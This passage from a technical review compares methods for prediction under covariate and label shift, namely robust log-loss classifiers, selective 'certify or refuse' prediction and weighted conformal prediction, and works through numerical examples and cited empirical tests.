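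Xu and colleagues show that moderate shifts may require neither weights nor extra caution. If large importance weights are rare enough, a flexible regression trained on unweighted source data has a target error of at most its source error times a logarithmic factor, plus a small remainder. Under different conditions, which two normal distributions with equal variance can meet, the factor grows more slowly than any power of the sample size. In their simulations, the unweighted estimate was sometimes more accurate than the reweighted one, even when the weights used the true density ratio. The constants in these bounds can still be very large, so the bounds guarantee little in the 100-variable example. For milder shifts with plenty of source data, the robust classifier's caution may do more harm than ordinary extrapolation.

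### When P(y|x) changes

The guarantee can hold even if P(y|x) differs between the source and target populations. When the density ratios are correct, the expected loss depends on the true labels only through their averages over the source inputs. The guarantee therefore holds if the target's P(y|x), applied to those inputs, would reproduce the measured statistics.

In the two-cell example, the source rates of positive labels are 0.9 in A and 0.6 in B, and the overall share of positives is 0.84. Suppose the target's rates are 1 in A and 0.2 in B, so that positives become a small minority in B. The overall share is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, so the expected loss stays at 0.880 bits.

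Suppose instead that the rate in A falls to 0.7 while B stays at 0.6. The share drops by 0.16 to 0.68, and the loss rises by θ times that drop, which is 0.596 × 0.16 nats, or 0.14 bits. This brings the loss to 1.018 bits, which is worse than the baseline. The guarantee is less sensitive to changes in cell B, even though B holds 80% of the target. If the rate in B fell from 0.6 to zero, the loss would rise only to 0.983 bits, because the prediction there was already close to 50%.

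An analyst who expects some drift can add slack for it. A slack of 0.16 would cover the fall in A, but the guaranteed loss would then be 0.970 bits, barely better than a uniform guess. The analyst also has to choose the slack without target labels.

Enabe and Provasi's tests on real data suggest that such changes are common enough to matter. They computed an upper bound on the target error rate that should have held at least 95% of the time, and checked it on six pairs of populations with ten runs each. It always held on the three pairs whose label frequencies were stable. On the other three, where the frequency of positive labels moved by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, it held in 40%, 30% and 0% of the runs, respectively. The worst case was a bank's telephone marketing data, where the share of customers who subscribed rose from 8.7% to 50.6%.

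They attribute the failures to a change in P(y|x). This is plausible but not certain, because covariate shift alone can change label frequencies, for example when customers who were always likely to subscribe become more common. They also capped the importance weights at 5, which could bias the bound in the same direction.

### Is a uniform answer useful?

Liu and Ziebart say the method's benefit is that it avoids the huge losses caused by over-optimistic extrapolation. A uniform answer does avoid them, and it can be useful if someone can respond by ordering another test or asking a specialist. But for that to help, the classifier has to separate the cases it can predict well from those it can't. In the 100-variable example, it would refer practically every patient to the specialist, which the hospital could do without a classifier. The near-uniform scores on some of the small datasets raise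 the same doubt.

A 50% prediction is also an odd way to express ignorance about a rare condition. If 1% of patients have a disease, a uniform prediction has an average log-loss of 1 bit, while a constant prediction of 1% has an average log-loss of 0.08 bits. The analyst could replace the uniform distribution with a base distribution, as the regression version does, and fall back on 1% where source data are sparse. The guarantee would then be relative to that base, and the analyst would need a reason to believe the 1% rate holds in the target.

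Reporting r(x) next to a 50% prediction would show whether the uncertainty comes from label noise or missing evidence. Users who need a decision can still take the top-scoring label, but they have little protection against errors.

### Refusing to answer

In selective prediction, a model can explicitly decline to answer. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who wants to answer at least a given share of target questions while getting at most a given share of those answers wrong. The method either certifies a policy as meeting both requirements with high probability or refuses to certify any policy. Without the minimum share of answers, a system could keep its error rate low by answering almost nothing. The log-loss guarantee has no such minimum, so a classifier can satisfy it with uniform predictions everywhere.

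In the two-cell example, the source share of 0.84 implies that at least 80% of cell A is positive. A system that answers "positive" in A and abstains in B is therefore wrong on at most 20% of the cases it answers, which make up a fifth of the target. For some users this is more helpful than an average log-loss of 0.880 bits over the whole target.

Certification also depends on the density ratio, which gives the importance weights. The method assumes that these weights have a known upper limit, which rules out target inputs that the source lacks. If the analyst knows only that limit and must learn the weights from data, no valid procedure can certify reliably in every such problem, however large the sample. The practical version therefore assumes that the weight is constant within each of a fixed number of groups of inputs.

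In a simulation with 1,024 settings, the method certified a policy in 583 when given the true weights but in only eight when it had to estimate them, with no recorded violations in either case. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact violated its guarantee significantly often in 662 settings. On a real task, where the questions shifted from Wikipedia articles to news, the method certified no policy. Withholding a guarantee is more informative to the operator than giving an unjustified one, but if the method certified policies this rarely, most operators would have no automated system.

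### Sets of plausible labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels, or a range of numbers, that contains the truth with a chosen probability. For a 90% guarantee, the analyst scores how badly a fitted model predicts held-out source examples and finds a threshold that 90% of the scores do not exceed. The set for a new input contains every label with a score up to that threshold. Under covariate shift, the weighted version counts each held-out example by its importance weight. As a precaution, it also includes the new input's weight at an infinite score.

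This precaution can produce a set containing every label, the counterpart to the uniform prediction. With 500 held-out examples whose weights average 1, this happens when a new input's weight exceeds about 56, because the input then carries more than 10% of the total weight and the threshold becomes infinite. A weight above 56 corresponds to a density ratio below 0.018. With 50,000 held-out examples, the density ratio would have to be below 0.00018. More data of the same kind does not make the robust classifier less cautious in this way if the statistics stay the same and the analyst already knows their averages accurately.

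Mittal and Gupta tested the weighted version on recorded movements of a robot arm. They kept the prediction model fixed and drew source and target examples from the same 192 movements, with small movements more common in the source and large ones in the target. Under the strongest shift, unweighted prediction sets with 90% nominal coverage contained the truth only 55.0% of the time. True weights raised this to 91.0% and estimated weights to 90.9%, but capping the estimated weights at 5 lowered it to 83.8%. The weights reduced the effective sample size from 500 to 73, which made the sets wider.

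The test made the weights easy to estimate, because they depended on one known variable and the domain classifier had exactly the right form. In general, estimated weights ŵ can reduce the guaranteed coverage by up to E_src|ŵ − w|. Unlike the loss in the robust classifier's guarantee, this reduction does not grow with any model coefficients. However, errors in the weights tend to be largest where source data are sparse.

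In the two-cell example, using ratios of 2 and 0.5 instead of 4 and 0.25 makes the method behave as if half of the target were in cell A, when the true share is 20%. Under Mittal and Gupta's sharper bound, the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 60%. The same mistake pushes the robust classifier's worst-case loss above the uniform baseline. With conformal prediction, the analyst does not have to choose statistics to constrain an adversary, but must assume that P(y|x) is the same in both populations. The change from rates of 0.9 and 0.6 to rates of 1 and 0.2 violates that assumption but leaves the robust guarantee intact.
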